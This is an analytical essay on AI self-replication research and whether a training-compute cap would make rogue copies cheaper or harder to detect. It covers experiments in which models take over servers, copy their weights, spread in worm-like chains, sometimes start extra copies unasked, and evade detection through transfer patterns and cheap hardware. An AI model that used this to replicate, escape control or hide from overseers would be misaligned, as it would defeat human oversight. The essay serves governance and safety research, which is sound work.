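In the easiest kind of test, a model is given a second machine and its login details. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes such a test of 32 open-weight models with between 1.7 billion and 123 billion parameters. Each model ran inside an agent scaffold, a program that lets a model type commands and read the results. The researchers told the model to start a copy of itself on the second machine, without saying how. It had to find its own files, move the weights and the scaffold across, install missing software and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered a greeting.

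Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded seven times, as often as Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-14B, the smallest successful model named in the paper, succeeded three times, although the introduction gives a success rate of only 10% for an unnamed model of about that size. No model with 12 billion parameters or fewer made a working copy of itself.

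At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of Qwen2.5-14B would need about 7 GB, so a modest gaming card could hold them, but the second machine in the test had an 80 GB data-centre card. Mistral Large fitted on that card only because the researchers used a quantised version, so quantisation does not rule out self-copying.

Models that scored higher on LiveBench, a broad public benchmark, were generally better at copying themselves. The correlation between score and success rate was 0.69, so general ability accounts for about half of the variation in success rate between models. No model with an average LiveBench score below 39 succeeded.

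Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, gave 21 models an easier job and did not tell them to copy themselves. Each model acted as an online service on a cluster, a group of machines managed by shared software, and had more requests than it could handle. It could fix this with a single command to run more copies of the service, which the management software would then make.

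Small size alone does not prevent a model from copying itself. Qwen3-8B started at least one copy in 80% of runs with its reasoning mode on and 90% with it off. Two older models of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, never copied themselves in ten runs each, although their larger relatives, with 405 billion and 72 billion parameters, did so in 80% and 100% of runs.

In a harder version of the test, the cluster kept shutting down copies of the service, and the lasting solution was to set up a separate new service. Qwen3-8B started extra copies in 60% of runs but never set up a new service. Qwen3-32B set one up in one of 20 runs. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in half of its runs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 70%, but Llama 3.1 405B never did. An 8-billion-parameter model could therefore start a copy, but nearly all the open-weight models usually failed to work out where the copy would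 be safe.

### Copying to a machine the model must take over

In both of those tests the model already had permission to use the machines. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research instead required their models to get control of a second server themselves, copy over their weights and software, and start a copy that answered requests. The researchers gave one prompt at the start and did not intervene again. The open-weight models split the work between two agents because the whole task did not fit in one conversation. The first agent took over the server and then launched the second to do the copying.

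The table leaves out runs in which the model refused. The three smaller Qwen models ran on a single A100 and the largest on two H100s.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the server | Made a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 6% |
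| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 81% |

The 122-billion-parameter model refused in 77 of its 124 runs, and the 27-billion-parameter model refused in 11 of 59. If refusals counted as failures, their success rates would be 7% and 27%. But excluding refusals makes sense for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can train the model not to refuse.

With so few runs, chance could easily produce the 27-billion-parameter model's 14-point lead over the 122-billion-parameter model, so the lead doesn't show that the smaller model is better at this. The smaller model is also from a later generation and used a different agent program. Many of the larger model's failures came at the handover. It took control of the server in 30 runs, but the second agent started in only 15 of them. Air and colleagues mostly attribute failures at the copying stage to overlong conversations and slow file transfers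 rather than a lack of ability.

The Claude models could not copy their own weights, which Anthropic keeps private, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Opus 4 took control of the server every time but rarely got the copy running. Opus 4.6's success shows that a model can install a different model on a new machine, so a large model could install a small one.

A copy is more worrying if it can make further copies. Air and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.6-27B on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started the model on the first machine only. It took over the second and started a copy there, which did the same to the third, and so on. The chain made three hops in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it. One successful chain doesn't show how often such chains succeed. If each hop worked a third of the time and each copy had a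 single try, only one chain in 27 would make three hops, but a copy that fails can try again. In tests inside containers (sealed-off environments that behave like separate machines), the 122-billion-parameter model succeeded in 9% of runs at the second hop and 6% at the third.

All the targets were easy to attack, because the researchers had planted a single simple weakness in each one, left out the defences a company would normally use, and told the model which server to attack. Every target also had a data-centre GPU with enough memory to run the model. Outside the laboratory, a model would have to find such servers itself. Few machines reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs, and Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable ones is probably the main obstacle. However, they did not train any model for the task or tune the agent programs to it, so someone who did could probably raise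 the success rates.

Air and colleagues describe the 27-billion-parameter model as running on consumer hardware, but they infer this from its size, and nobody in the experiment used a home graphics card. The inference seems reasonable for memory, since the model fits on a home card at 4 bits. They did not test whether a 4-bit version makes more mistakes over a long series of commands. Careful 4-bit methods lower scores on reasoning benchmarks only slightly, so a large increase in mistakes would be surprising.

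### Household devices

The Anthropic paper *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) looked at much weaker hardware, such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. It found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the separate steps. For example, a 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. But the models made mistakes when they had to combine the steps.

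*Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports that only one of the open-weight models Zhou and Freeman tested completed the whole cycle. This was GLM-5.2, a large model with 753 billion parameters. In four of five trials, it reached all eight cloud machines in a network set up to imitate Android devices. The imitation devices accepted connections without a login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper limit on what would happen with real ones. The imitation devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, which directed the copying from a separate server.

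Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that none of this was self-replication. He is right under the Fudan definition, which requires a copy to keep working after the original is gone. Here, switching off the server would have ended the spread. The experiment is better evidence that a large model can spread software across many weak machines than that a small model can keep itself running.

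These results seem to conflict with those of Air and colleagues, whose 27-billion-parameter model completed the whole task in a third of runs. This may be because Air and colleagues used ordinary GPU servers, for which standard software for running models already exists, while an Android box requires much more improvisation.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and small models that carry their own weights may follow soon after. They call the date a rough estimate, and it depends on how one measures the gap between small models and the best open-weight ones. On the older Artificial Analysis index, the gap had almost closed by August. On the newer index, small models are well behind on long practical tasks, and copying is a task of that kind.

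Even if a model managed to copy itself onto household devices, the copy would run slowly. Zhou and Freeman split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 TV boxes and got 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, an agent that has to write 100,000 tokens to make its next copy would need about three days.

### Size and generation

Within one generation of models, larger ones copy themselves more often. In the overload test of Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had success rates of 0%, 70% and 80%. Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters had success rates of 0%, 40% and 100%.

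But a newer model can do what an older one of similar size could not:

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding copies under load (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B: 0% | Qwen3-8B: 80–90% |
| Adding copies under load (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-32B: 40% | Qwen3-32B: 100% |
| Adding copies under load (Zhang and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 70B: 70% | Llama 3.3 70B: 0% |
| Taking over a server and copying (Air and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B: 0% | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B: 13% |

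The Llama models are an odd exception. In the harder test, where the cluster kept shutting the service down, the newer model started extra copies in 40% of runs and the older one in none. The newer one also got further on average in the Fudan test, so a single task can be misleading about which model is more capable. The difference in the last row, no successes in 25 runs against four in 31, could be chance. The share of runs in which that row's two models took control of the server, 36% and 81%, is firmer evidence of improvement.

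Success rates rose fastest among closed models of undisclosed size. Claude Opus rose from 6% to 81% in the nine months between version 4 and version 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never made a working copy, but GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, made one in 33% of runs, the same rate as Qwen3.6-27B.

A quite different task gave similar results. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) asked models to write a short program that trains a tiny new language model, which must then write out the same program so that the cycle can continue. Hintze's initial example program produces a model with about 1.2 million parameters that can only write out the program, so a model that writes such a program is not copying itself. Five of nine leading models succeeded. Among seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B succeeded. None of 18 models with up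 to 30 billion parameters succeeded when Hintze ran them locally at 4 bits.

Hintze goes too far in taking this as a sign that the models people can run on their own computers can't yet write such a program, because both of the successful open-weight models would fit on one large consumer card at 4 bits. The models run locally were also mostly older or much smaller, so their failures don't show whether size, age or quantisation was the cause. Newer models don't always do better either, since Qwen3.8 27B failed where its predecessor had succeeded, although each had only one conversation in which to try.

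A model copying itself in the real world would not need this skill, because it could copy its weight file exactly and with little compute. Training a new model to imitate it takes far more compute and loses much of its ability. Hintze had a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model train a new model of the same size on two billion tokens of text the first model had generated, which would take about three days on an RTX 5090. The new model recovered only about a third of its parent's margin over random guessing on a set of benchmarks.

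A developer could probably train a model that copies itself to an easy target without breaking even the strictest proposed training-compute cap. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.6 on as much text as Qwen3, the dense 27-billion-parameter model took far more compute to train than MIRI's cap allows, but the sparse Qwen3.6-35B-A3B stayed under the cap. The sparse model also made working copies of itself, though less often than the dense one.

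This estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and any help the sparse model had from larger teacher models. Still, both models are already public, and MIRI's draft would let people keep using them. A cap agreed now would come too late to keep basic self-copying out of compact models, but it could still affect how well future ones do against harder targets.

### Copying is easier than surviving

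An autonomous copy also has to last. *RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures four abilities this takes: obtaining the model's weights, installing the model on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to the machines while avoiding human control. Its 20 groups of tasks use simulated versions of services such as payment processors wherever possible.

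AISI tested seven leading models. With ten attempts at each task, the best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups, and on the hardest versions of nine groups. The models were good at renting machines through providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All of them failed a simple identity check like those banks use, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

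According to AISI, a model that fails at a necessary part of replication probably can't replicate unaided, but one that passes every part separately might still fail to combine them. The errors that Zhou and Freeman saw in small models were of this second kind.

The first of the four abilities hardly matters for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face without being told to, instead of moving them from the first machine.

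Air and colleagues report that success on AISI's simplified self-replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the underlying abilities are improving only in controlled, simplified environments. These figures are a year old, and AISI measured only the leading models, regardless of size. The best compact models of late 2026 may well score about as high as the leaders did in 2025, but that is a guess from other tests. Compact models trail the best ones by roughly six months to a year on general benchmarks, and Qwen3.6-27B did better than Claude Opus 4 in the test by Air and colleagues.

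In the longest test of a spreading agent, each run lasted a week. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, released an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, on an isolated laboratory network. In 15 runs, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 of the network's 33 machines, in chains of up to seven generations, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Jack Clark reports in the Import AI newsletter that the copying step alone succeeded 88% of the time, and notes that the worm had ready-made tools for it.

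The worm ran open-weight models on the machines it had taken over, so it never had to earn money or pass an identity check. Stolen computing power can therefore replace one of the four abilities. A copy on a machine without a GPU can also use a model running elsewhere on the network. This weakens the link between a model's size and how far it can spread, because a few machines with good GPUs can serve many without them.

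The researchers had made that network vulnerable on purpose and did not try to hide the worm. Ordinary measures such as installing security updates, isolating infected machines and cancelling stolen passwords would still stop it from spreading. The laboratory test also lasted only a week, much less than the years of running that Kinniment and colleagues had in mind when they defined the full ability.

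Someone who wants to release a self-copying model can fill some of the remaining gaps by opening the accounts, passing the identity check and paying for the first machines. They can then leave the model to run on its own. The identity check is a much greater obstacle to a model that escapes without human help.

A model that can copy itself won't necessarily try to do so without instructions. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the models started more copies than they needed under some conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 never did so in the overload test but did in 90% of runs when the cluster was shutting its service down. These models had been told to keep a service running, and starting extra copies is an understandable way to do that, so the results are weak evidence that the models would try to spread without that task.

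Surviving is likely to be much harder for small models than copying themselves, because it takes many more steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps almost never. A better model makes fewer mistakes, and detects and corrects more of them. Surviving for months, while machines disappear and defenders respond, is a far longer task than making one copy in an hour on a known server, so large models will probably manage it first.

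## Would copies of a capped model be cheaper to run?

To last for months, a copy has to pay for its hardware or steal it. The objection's third step is that copies of a compact model cost less, but "cost" can mean the rent on the least hardware that runs one copy, the price of each token, or the price of a finished task. A cap would lower the minimum rent for the best available model, but it would probably make finished tasks more expensive, because a weaker model often needs more tokens to get the same result.

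### Starting one copy

In May 2026, Air and colleagues estimated that renting the A100 that ran their 27-billion-parameter model cost $1–2 an hour, and that renting the two H100s that ran their 122-billion-parameter model cost $5–8. Prices later that year were still within both ranges. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) reports that the cloud company Massed Compute listed an A100 at about $1.35 an hour in October. That month, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in completed transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives late-November prices of $2.95 an hour for an H100 and $10.85 for a B300.

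Home graphics cards are much cheaper to rent. On 3 December, the lower-priced listings for cards with 24 to 32 GB of memory ranged from $0.16 to $0.38 an hour in the *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)*.

| Model | Hardware | Rent per hour | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits | one RTX 3090 (24 GB) | $0.17 | $124 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B at 4 bits | one GB10 (119 GB) | $0.32 | $234 |
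| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B at 4 bits | one A100 (80 GB) | $1.35 | $986 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B at 8 bits | two H100s | $5.90 | $4,300 |
| Kimi K3 | eight B300s | $87 | $63,000 |
| Kimi K3, recommended size | 64 B300s | $694 | $507,000 |

Starting one copy of K3 therefore costs about 500 times as much as starting one copy of the compact model. Moonshot AI recommends 64 accelerators, which would cost $189 an hour with H100s, but a single copy needs far fewer.

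The middle model is surprisingly cheap to run on a GB10, the chip in Nvidia's DGX Spark. The GB10 has a lot of slow memory. It rents for only twice as much as an RTX 3090 but can run a model with over four times as many parameters. A copy would write at most about 50 tokens per second, which is enough for most work.

Prices for the newest chips are less certain. EconoTimes gives $9.52 an hour for a B200, while *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) reports $8.92 from the data company Ornn and $6.62 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The lowest B300 listing in GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* is $3.51 an hour, so if eight were available at that price, running a copy of K3 would cost about $28 an hour. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that B200 spot rents rose 28% between May and November, clearly more than H100 and A100 rents. Small models can run on the older chips,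 so their advantage in entry price has grown this year.

The next table gives the price of the hardware needed to run the best dense model for each training budget a cap might allow. The models are stored at 4 bits, and the hardware is priced in the same way as before. Each set-up could generate at most about 40 to 65 tokens per second for one user.

| Training compute | Best dense size | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware | Rent per hour |
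|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 billion | 15 GB | one RTX 3090 | $0.17 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 91 billion | 46 GB | one A100 | $1.35 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 289 billion | 145 GB | four A100s | $5.40 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2.9 trillion | 1,450 GB | eight B300s | $87 |

The objection is right about the cost of starting a copy when both models are dense. The best dense model under MIRI's cap would cost a quarter as much to start as a 289-billion-parameter dense model trained with ten times the compute. But the cap also favours sparse models, which need more memory. The 456-billion-parameter sparse model that might be the best design under the cap would cost as much to start as the 289-billion-parameter dense model, because both need four A100s.

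### Producing a token

The minimum hardware needed to run a large model is expensive, but it can run many instances at once. K3 generates 118 tokens per second for a single user on sixteen GB300s. If those chips rent for as much as B300s, they cost $174 an hour, or about $410 per million tokens. Qwen3.6-27B generates at most 67 tokens per second on an RTX 3090, which comes to about 70 cents per million. With one user each, K3 costs nearly 600 times as much per token as Qwen3.6-27B.

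Batching narrows this gap by using each weight for many conversations every time the chip fetches it. vLLM's settings for K3 allow 56 simultaneous requests on sixteen slightly older chips. If the GB300s served 56 conversations at half the single-user speed, a million tokens would cost about $15 and each instance would cost $3.10 an hour, still well above the 17 cents for a compact copy with a card to itself.

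For the 122-billion-parameter model, the disadvantage disappears. vLLM's guide allows 64 requests at once on one AMD accelerator. GPUTable's lowest price for the MI325X, the chip used in that guide's speed test, is $2.88 an hour, or 4.5 cents an hour per instance. Four short conversations sharing an RTX 3090 would cost about the same, at 4 cents an hour each. When a chip handles enough conversations that arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, its cost per token depends mainly on the model's active parameters. K3 has about four times as many active parameters as the compact model, while the 122-billion-parameter model has fewer than half as many as the compact model.

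Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates the cost of batched tokens at 1 September spot rents. It compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a sparse model with 5.1 billion active parameters, with Llama 2 70B, an older dense model. The base case allows for the slower speeds of a service that must answer users promptly.

| Chip | gpt-oss-120b, full use | gpt-oss-120b, base case | Llama 2 70B, full use | Llama 2 70B, base case |
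|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.12 | $0.29 | $0.28 | $0.75 |
| H100 | $0.27 | $0.64 | $0.26 | $0.68 |
| H200 | $0.35 | $0.98 | $0.32 | $0.81 |
| B200 | $0.15 | $0.47 | $0.16 | $0.39 |

All figures are dollars per million output tokens, for computing alone. The sparse model has far more parameters in total but costs less than half as much per token as the dense model on the A100, and about the same on the newer chips. The A100 may look cheaper than the H100 partly because the two sparse results come from different set-ups and Ornn had to estimate the dense A100 figures. Still, running these models on an old chip clearly doesn't cost much more.

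The base case costs two to three times as much as full use, and a copy working alone would be even further from full use. Its operator pays rent on the hardware even while the copy waits for a web page to load or an email to arrive. Batching helps only an operator with enough work for many instances in one place and enough money to rent the whole installation before the first instance brings in any revenue.

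### Finishing a task

A weaker model can often match a stronger one by writing a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimated how much longer in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, as part of a fellowship with MIRI's technical governance team. The paper combined test runs from Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models by training compute, averaged the ten best scores in each range of token counts, and found how many tokens each group needed to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions.

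Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach that score, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (25-fold), but its token counts differ by a factor of about 14. The counts appear to be totals for the whole test. If each of its 198 questions was asked once, the models averaged about 8,100 and 560 tokens per question, respectively.

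The smaller model does less work for each of those tokens. The best dense size grows with the square root of training compute, so a tenfold cut makes the model √10, or about 3.2, times smaller. If it needs k times as many tokens, then

relative compute per task = k ÷ √10

With k at 14.4, the capped model uses about 4.5 times as much compute as the larger model to reach the same score. It would use less only if it needed fewer than 3.2 times as many tokens.

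The result is sensitive to k. With the post's 25-fold figure, the capped model would use eight times as much compute per task as the larger model. Ruiloba Portilla cites an earlier estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI that saving a factor of ten in training compute takes 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. That estimate counts compute rather than tokens, so it can be compared directly with the 4.5-fold and eightfold figures. All three favour the larger model.

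The calculation assumes dense models of the best size for their training budgets, but most of the models in the data were probably sparse or overtrained. It also leaves out the cost of reading the cache, which grows with the length of the chain of reasoning, so including it would make the capped model compare less favourably. The comparison is between groups of existing models, which may differ in age and training methods as well as compute, and the training compute of most closed models is an estimate. The 14-fold factor comes from one score on one test, although Ruiloba Portilla found a similar, tenfold difference on a test of reasoning over long documents.

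Two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, give some idea of how these assumptions matter. They fall on either side of MIRI's cap, with about 5.5 × 10^23 and 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark at every token budget. It has only 1.4 times as many active parameters (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion), so the smaller model saves much less compute per token than the formula implies. If the smaller model needed 14 times as many tokens to get the same result, it would use ten times as much compute.

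Training a dense 27-billion-parameter model within MIRI's cap instead of on the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen3 would hurt its performance about as much as a 2.2-fold cut in effective training compute. If the trade-off between training compute and tokens per task on GPQA Diamond also holds for this smaller difference, the capped model needs about 2.5 times as many tokens per task. The capped and uncapped models run on the same home graphics card at the same rent, so in that case the cap would raise the cost of a task for a compact dense model.

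### Where extra tokens stop helping

A capped model can't keep improving by generating more tokens. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by the half-year of their release and found that, in every group, scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens. Models trained with more compute scored higher with the same number of tokens. The point at which scores level off has generally risen over time, so these limits may change, but there are too few data to tell how fast.

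The gain from extra tokens also depends on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much from each increase in thinking as gpt-oss-20b did. On tau2-bench, which tests conversations involving tool use, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage was generally greatest on the harder benchmarks. This suggests that a copy of a capped model maintaining itself could handle routine steps cheaply, perhaps with hardly any extra tokens, but would have trouble with unfamiliar problems.

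Trying repeatedly might get around some of these limits. Ruiloba Portilla didn't study repeated attempts, but Roberts and colleagues found that small overtrained models do well when they can try many times and check the answers. A copy can check whether a server has started, for example, but it can't as easily check whether an email has made someone suspicious, and it may lose the account if an attempt fails.

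Renting more hardware will not give a capped model a dangerous ability that lies beyond the point where its scores level off. The price of reaching abilities below that point was already falling fast without a cap. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis index has fallen at a median rate of 73-fold a year. A weighted average gives 27-fold, leaving out one score threshold distorted by OpenAI's expensive o1 model. A cap would slow the part of that decline that comes from longer training runs and increasingly strong teacher models, so copies with a given ability would probably take longer to become cheap to run.

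### Heavier thinking means fewer copies

The philosopher Toby Ord examines the wider effects of this shift from training to inference in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). He points out that if a developer gets better performance by using 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed. Either way, the total work done each day falls 100-fold. The first systems to match human workers might even cost more than the workers do.

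The capped model has a milder version of this problem. Someone with 1,000 A100s could run 1,000 copies of the 91-billion-parameter capped model, with one chip each, or 250 copies of the 289-billion-parameter model, with four chips each. Four chips read the larger model's weights slightly faster than one chip reads the smaller model's, so on a task where the capped model needs 14 times as many tokens, each larger copy would finish about 18 times as fast. The 250 larger copies would therefore do about 4.5 times as much work in total as the 1,000 smaller ones. The smaller copies would have an advantage only if the number of copies mattered more than their total output, for instance because defenders had to shut down every copy.

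Ord also argues that stolen weights are less valuable when a model needs a lot of inference, because a thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model. For example, training a model at MIRI's cap costs around a million dollars, and renting an A100 for each of 1,000 copies costs almost as much in a month. By the same reasoning, open-weight models are less useful and less worrying when they need a lot of inference.

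He makes an exception for someone who needs good results on only a few tasks, such as finding information for a biological weapon. That person can use an enormous amount of inference per task, which makes many more models good enough. A copy could similarly use little inference most of the time and a lot on the one step that gets it a new server. The 4.5-fold penalty would then apply only to the difficult parts of its work, which weakens the case against capped copies.

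Ord's most worrying example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference to perform like one trained with 10^27. Ruiloba Portilla's data imply about 3,000 times as many tokens if the 14-fold factor applied to each tenfold step in training compute, so Ord's figure is the right order of magnitude. But Ord and Ruiloba Portilla both note that performance levels off as inference increases, and few existing models could make good use of that many extra tokens.

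### What a copy must earn

A copy that rents its hardware breaks even when its income covers the rent. The compact model on an RTX 3090 needs to earn 17 cents an hour, or about $4 a day. The best dense model under MIRI's cap needs to earn $32 a day, the one trained with ten times the compute needs $130, and a single copy of K3 on eight B300s needs over $2,000.

Selling text by the token would be a poor way for a copy to earn its rent. GPU rents rose during 2026 while the price of AI output fell. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A compact copy working alone pays at least 70 cents in rent per million tokens, while Ornn estimates that a batched service at full use spends 12 to 35 cents on computing for the same number. The copy would have to turn to crime or sell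 finished work that customers could not get more cheaply from a legitimate service.

The break-even price of finished work also depends on thinking time. The table assumes a task that takes the 289-billion-parameter model 10,000 tokens, and applies the trade-off between model size and thinking time from GPQA Diamond to the other models. It also assumes that each copy runs alone on its hardware, at the highest speed that memory bandwidth allows.

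| Dense model | Hardware | Tokens for the task | Time | Lowest price that covers the rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion, trained on 36 trillion tokens | one RTX 3090 | 108,000 | 27 minutes | $0.08 |
| 27 billion, under a 10^24 FLOP cap | one RTX 3090 | 270,000 | 67 minutes | $0.19 |
| 91 billion, under a 10^24 FLOP cap | one A100 | 144,000 | 55 minutes | $1.24 |
| 289 billion, trained with 10^25 FLOP | four A100s | 10,000 | 3 minutes | $0.27 |

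The two compact models do best because home graphics cards are cheap to rent. Per unit of memory bandwidth, an RTX 3090 costs about a quarter as much to rent as an A100. This supports the objection's claim that copies of compact models are cheap to run, even after allowing for the extra thinking. But the cheapest of the four models is one that developers would not be allowed to train under MIRI's cap. The capped version's price would have to be more than twice as high, and the best dense model under the cap would be the most expensive.

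These prices are rough, and the small models' are probably too low. A card with 24 GB has little room for the cache of a 270,000-token chain, so the copy would have to split the task into several conversations. Running several tasks at once would also change how the models rank on price. Four A100s have over 170 GB left for caches after loading the largest model, so running ten tasks at once might bring its price down to about 3 cents, whereas an RTX 3090 has room for only a few tasks. An operator with plenty of work would therefore prefer the large model, but a lone copy with a few dollars would have to start with a small one.

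Moving to new hardware adds little to the cost. In tests by Air and colleagues, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, which costs about a dollar in rent on an A100. A copy that earns twice its own rent can pay for a second one, but the second must then find customers of its own. At a rent of 17 cents an hour, customers and a working payment account are likely to be harder to get than the money.

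Some copies would run on hardware that nobody has to rent. A person who already owns an RTX 5090 can run a compact copy for the price of the electricity, about 12 cents an hour at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a copy runs on a stolen machine, as the laboratory worm of Guan and colleagues did, the machine's owner pays for the electricity. Such a copy is limited by how many suitable machines it can reach and how long it can keep them, not by the cost of a task. A small footprint is an advantage here, because far more computers have a 24 GB graphics card than have four A100s.

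## Would copies be harder to find?

Copies of compact models would be harder to find than copies of very large ones. A compact model requires less data transfer to copy, uses less electricity, costs less to run on rented machines and works on hardware that no government tracks. But some clues come from what a copy does after it arrives, and those depend much less on its size. MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict who may hold large groups of chips, which would make copies of the largest models easier to find than they are now.

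### Moving the weights

A model that carries its own weights to a new machine has to send the whole file. At full speed this takes

seconds = 8 × file size in gigabytes ÷ speed in gigabits per second

The 8 converts bytes to bits. The table compares one gigabit per second, common on office networks and servers, with 20 megabits per second, a plausible home upload speed.

| Model | File | At 1 gigabit/s | At 20 megabits/s |
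|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits | 14 GB | 2 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| Best dense model under a 10^24 FLOP cap, at 4 bits | 46 GB | 6 minutes | 5 hours |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, as Air and colleagues ran it | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 13 hours |
| 456-billion-parameter sparse model at 4 bits | 228 GB | 30 minutes | 25 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours | 7 days |

The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told The Guardian in May 2026 that moving 100 GB through a company's network would be conspicuous. Hintze likewise argues that anyone covertly spreading a current model would be easy to detect, because large models need so much storage and computation, but adds that better hardware and algorithms may change this. Hintze makes the point in passing and did not test it.

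Air and colleagues are less confident. They agree that a spreading copy produces signals a defender can look for, such as large file transfers, unusual activity on graphics chips, new model-serving programs and network scans. But companies that work with AI move large models and start new model servers all the time. The agents in their tests also moved the weights in several ways and set up each copy differently, so a defender who watches for one pattern would miss many of them.

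Both sides can be right, because they have different networks in mind. Sending 119 GB out of a server at night would be strange at a law firm but routine at a company that trains models. Since a 119 GB model needs data-centre chips, most of the machines that could receive it probably belong to companies that train models, which favours Air and colleagues. O'Reilly's argument is also weaker for smaller files. A 14 GB file is about as much data as two hours of high-quality streamed video, and few companies would investigate a transfer just because it was that large.

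Some agents copy themselves by downloading the weights from a public site instead, as a few did in those tests. A defender therefore has to watch incoming downloads as well as outgoing transfers. The Alignment Forum post *personality self replicators* describes agents that file size would not help to detect. Frameworks such as OpenClaw define an agent by a few text files of about 50 KB in total, and the agent can copy those without moving any weights. The agent still needs a model to run on. If a company hosts that model, it can see the agent's requests and cut it off.

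Defenders also have limited time. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes in the tests by Air and colleagues, who cite a 2024 report from the security firm Mandiant that companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. A copy that doubled every hour could become a thousand copies in ten hours if it never failed or ran out of machines, but real targets are much scarcer than this assumes. The median also covers all kinds of intrusions, many of them much harder to notice than a 119 GB transfer.

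Copies would spread more slowly over household devices, where Zhou and Freeman estimate their number would take days to double. If the number doubled every three days, one copy would become only about ten after ten days. But hardly anyone monitors a television box, so detection could take far longer than on a company's network.

### Processor use and power

An RTX 5090 running a compact model at full load draws about 0.6 kilowatts, less than an electric heater. The eight B300s that K3 needs draw around 11 kilowatts before cooling. That much power would stand out in a house but not in an office building with its own server room.

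A copy of K3 would be no easier to find by satellite or through its electricity use than a copy of a 27-billion-parameter model, because both run on too little hardware to stand out. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, partly from their size and electricity use, but that is hundreds of times what one copy of K3 needs.

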